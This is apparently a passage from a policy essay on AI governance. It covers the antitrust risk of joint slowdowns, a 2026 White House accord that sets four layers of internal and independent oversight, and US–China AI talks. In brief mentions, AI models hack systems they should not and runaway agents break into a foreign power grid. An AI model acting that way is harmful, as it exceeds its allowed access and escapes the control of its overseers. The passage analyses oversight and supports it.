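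Companies that agree to slow down together may break the law. The Sherman Act, the main US competition law, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts are especially hostile to agreements that limit output, because customers end up with fewer or worse products. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to delay their next models by six months, customers would get worse products than they would have under competition. Companies that break this law face large fines, their executives can go to prison, and private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses.

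The Supreme Court has rejected an antitrust defense very similar to the safety defense that AI developers could offer for a joint slowdown. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court replied that Congress had already decided in favor of competition, and that an industry can't exempt itself because it thinks competition is harmful. A joint AI slowdown isn't identical to a bidding ban, and a court might accept narrow safety standards, but lawyers would have good reason to be nervous.

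Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption before working on safety. That is true of steps a company takes alone, such as admitting evaluators or pausing its own training. Companies can also lobby together for a law, because courts generally protect joint lobbying as political speech. Joint limits on speed are harder. Amodei admits that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. A lawsuit already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow down. Public statements like those of September 12 could help a plaintiff argue that there was an agreement.

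Congress could solve this with an exemption or by ordering every frontier developer to slow down. An order seems better because companies could obey it without making any agreement with each other, and any company that refused would be breaking the law. An exemption would let willing companies cooperate but wouldn't bind Zuckerberg. It could also protect the cartel that Sacks fears, unless it covered only published limits approved by a regulator and excluded discussions of prices or customers.

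### The White House Accord

The US government's main response so far asks companies to supervise themselves. On September 29, Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's new name for AI in general. The signatories were Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. It says frontier developers should have four layers of control:

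1. Internal controls on what models can do and how they behave during training and use, including whether they hack systems they shouldn't.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives all their reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no new legal requirements and mentions future laws only as a possibility. Amodei called it "a start", and Sacks credited Trump's leadership with getting the companies to accept responsibility for safety.

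The accord could still have some effect. A signatory that falsely claimed to have an independent auditor would be taking a legal risk, because American regulators can act against companies that deceive consumers, and shareholders can sue companies that mislead them. The third and fourth layers would also improve on what some companies have now, since the AI Safety Index could not determine who could stop a release at Google without executives' agreement.

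But none of the four layers limits how fast a company may go, so a company could have excellent controls at all four and still double its rate of progress. That may explain how Zuckerberg could sign the accord two weeks after rejecting a coordinated slowdown.

### The United States and China

The United States can slow down only so much unless China does too. Amodei accepts this, and he sorts possible agreements with China and other adversaries by difficulty. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as helping to make biological weapons. A harder one would require tests before release, perhaps through a global standards body. The hardest would limit how fast AI improves itself. He argues that slowing from extremely fast to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage, and he compares such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each side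 able to deter the other.

The Cold War comparison is more helpful for understanding motives than for working out how to check compliance. American and Soviet satellites could count missile silos, but they can't see progress in AI, which happens in software. Enforcing a slower pace would require inspectors or chip monitoring inside both countries, and neither government has agreed to that.

The two governments have agreed to much less. After Trump hosted Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Amodei welcomed the channel. It could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, for example if runaway agents from an American company broke into a Chinese power grid and Beijing took it for an attack by the US military. But the company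 would have to recognize the agents as its own quickly enough for Beijing to be warned in time. The channel also doesn't show either government how fast the other is developing AI.

The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement after the talks mentioned this agreement. In 2024, Joe Biden and Xi had reached a narrower understanding that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. An oral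 agreement on all military decisions made with AI would go further, but each side could later remember it differently.

Chinese developers have shown little interest in slowing down. The day after the September endorsements, Berkowitz wrote that nobody in China was changing their mind in a similar way. China's talk of human control shows that its government recognizes the danger, but a country can promise to keep AI under control and still build it quickly. Chinese officials also have reason to be suspicious, because Amodei wants China to accept limits while the United States keeps restricting the chips it can buy. Chinese negotiators might reasonably ask for looser export controls in return for agreeing to slow down, and the United States would have to decide whether slowing both countries was worth giving up part of its advantage in computing power.
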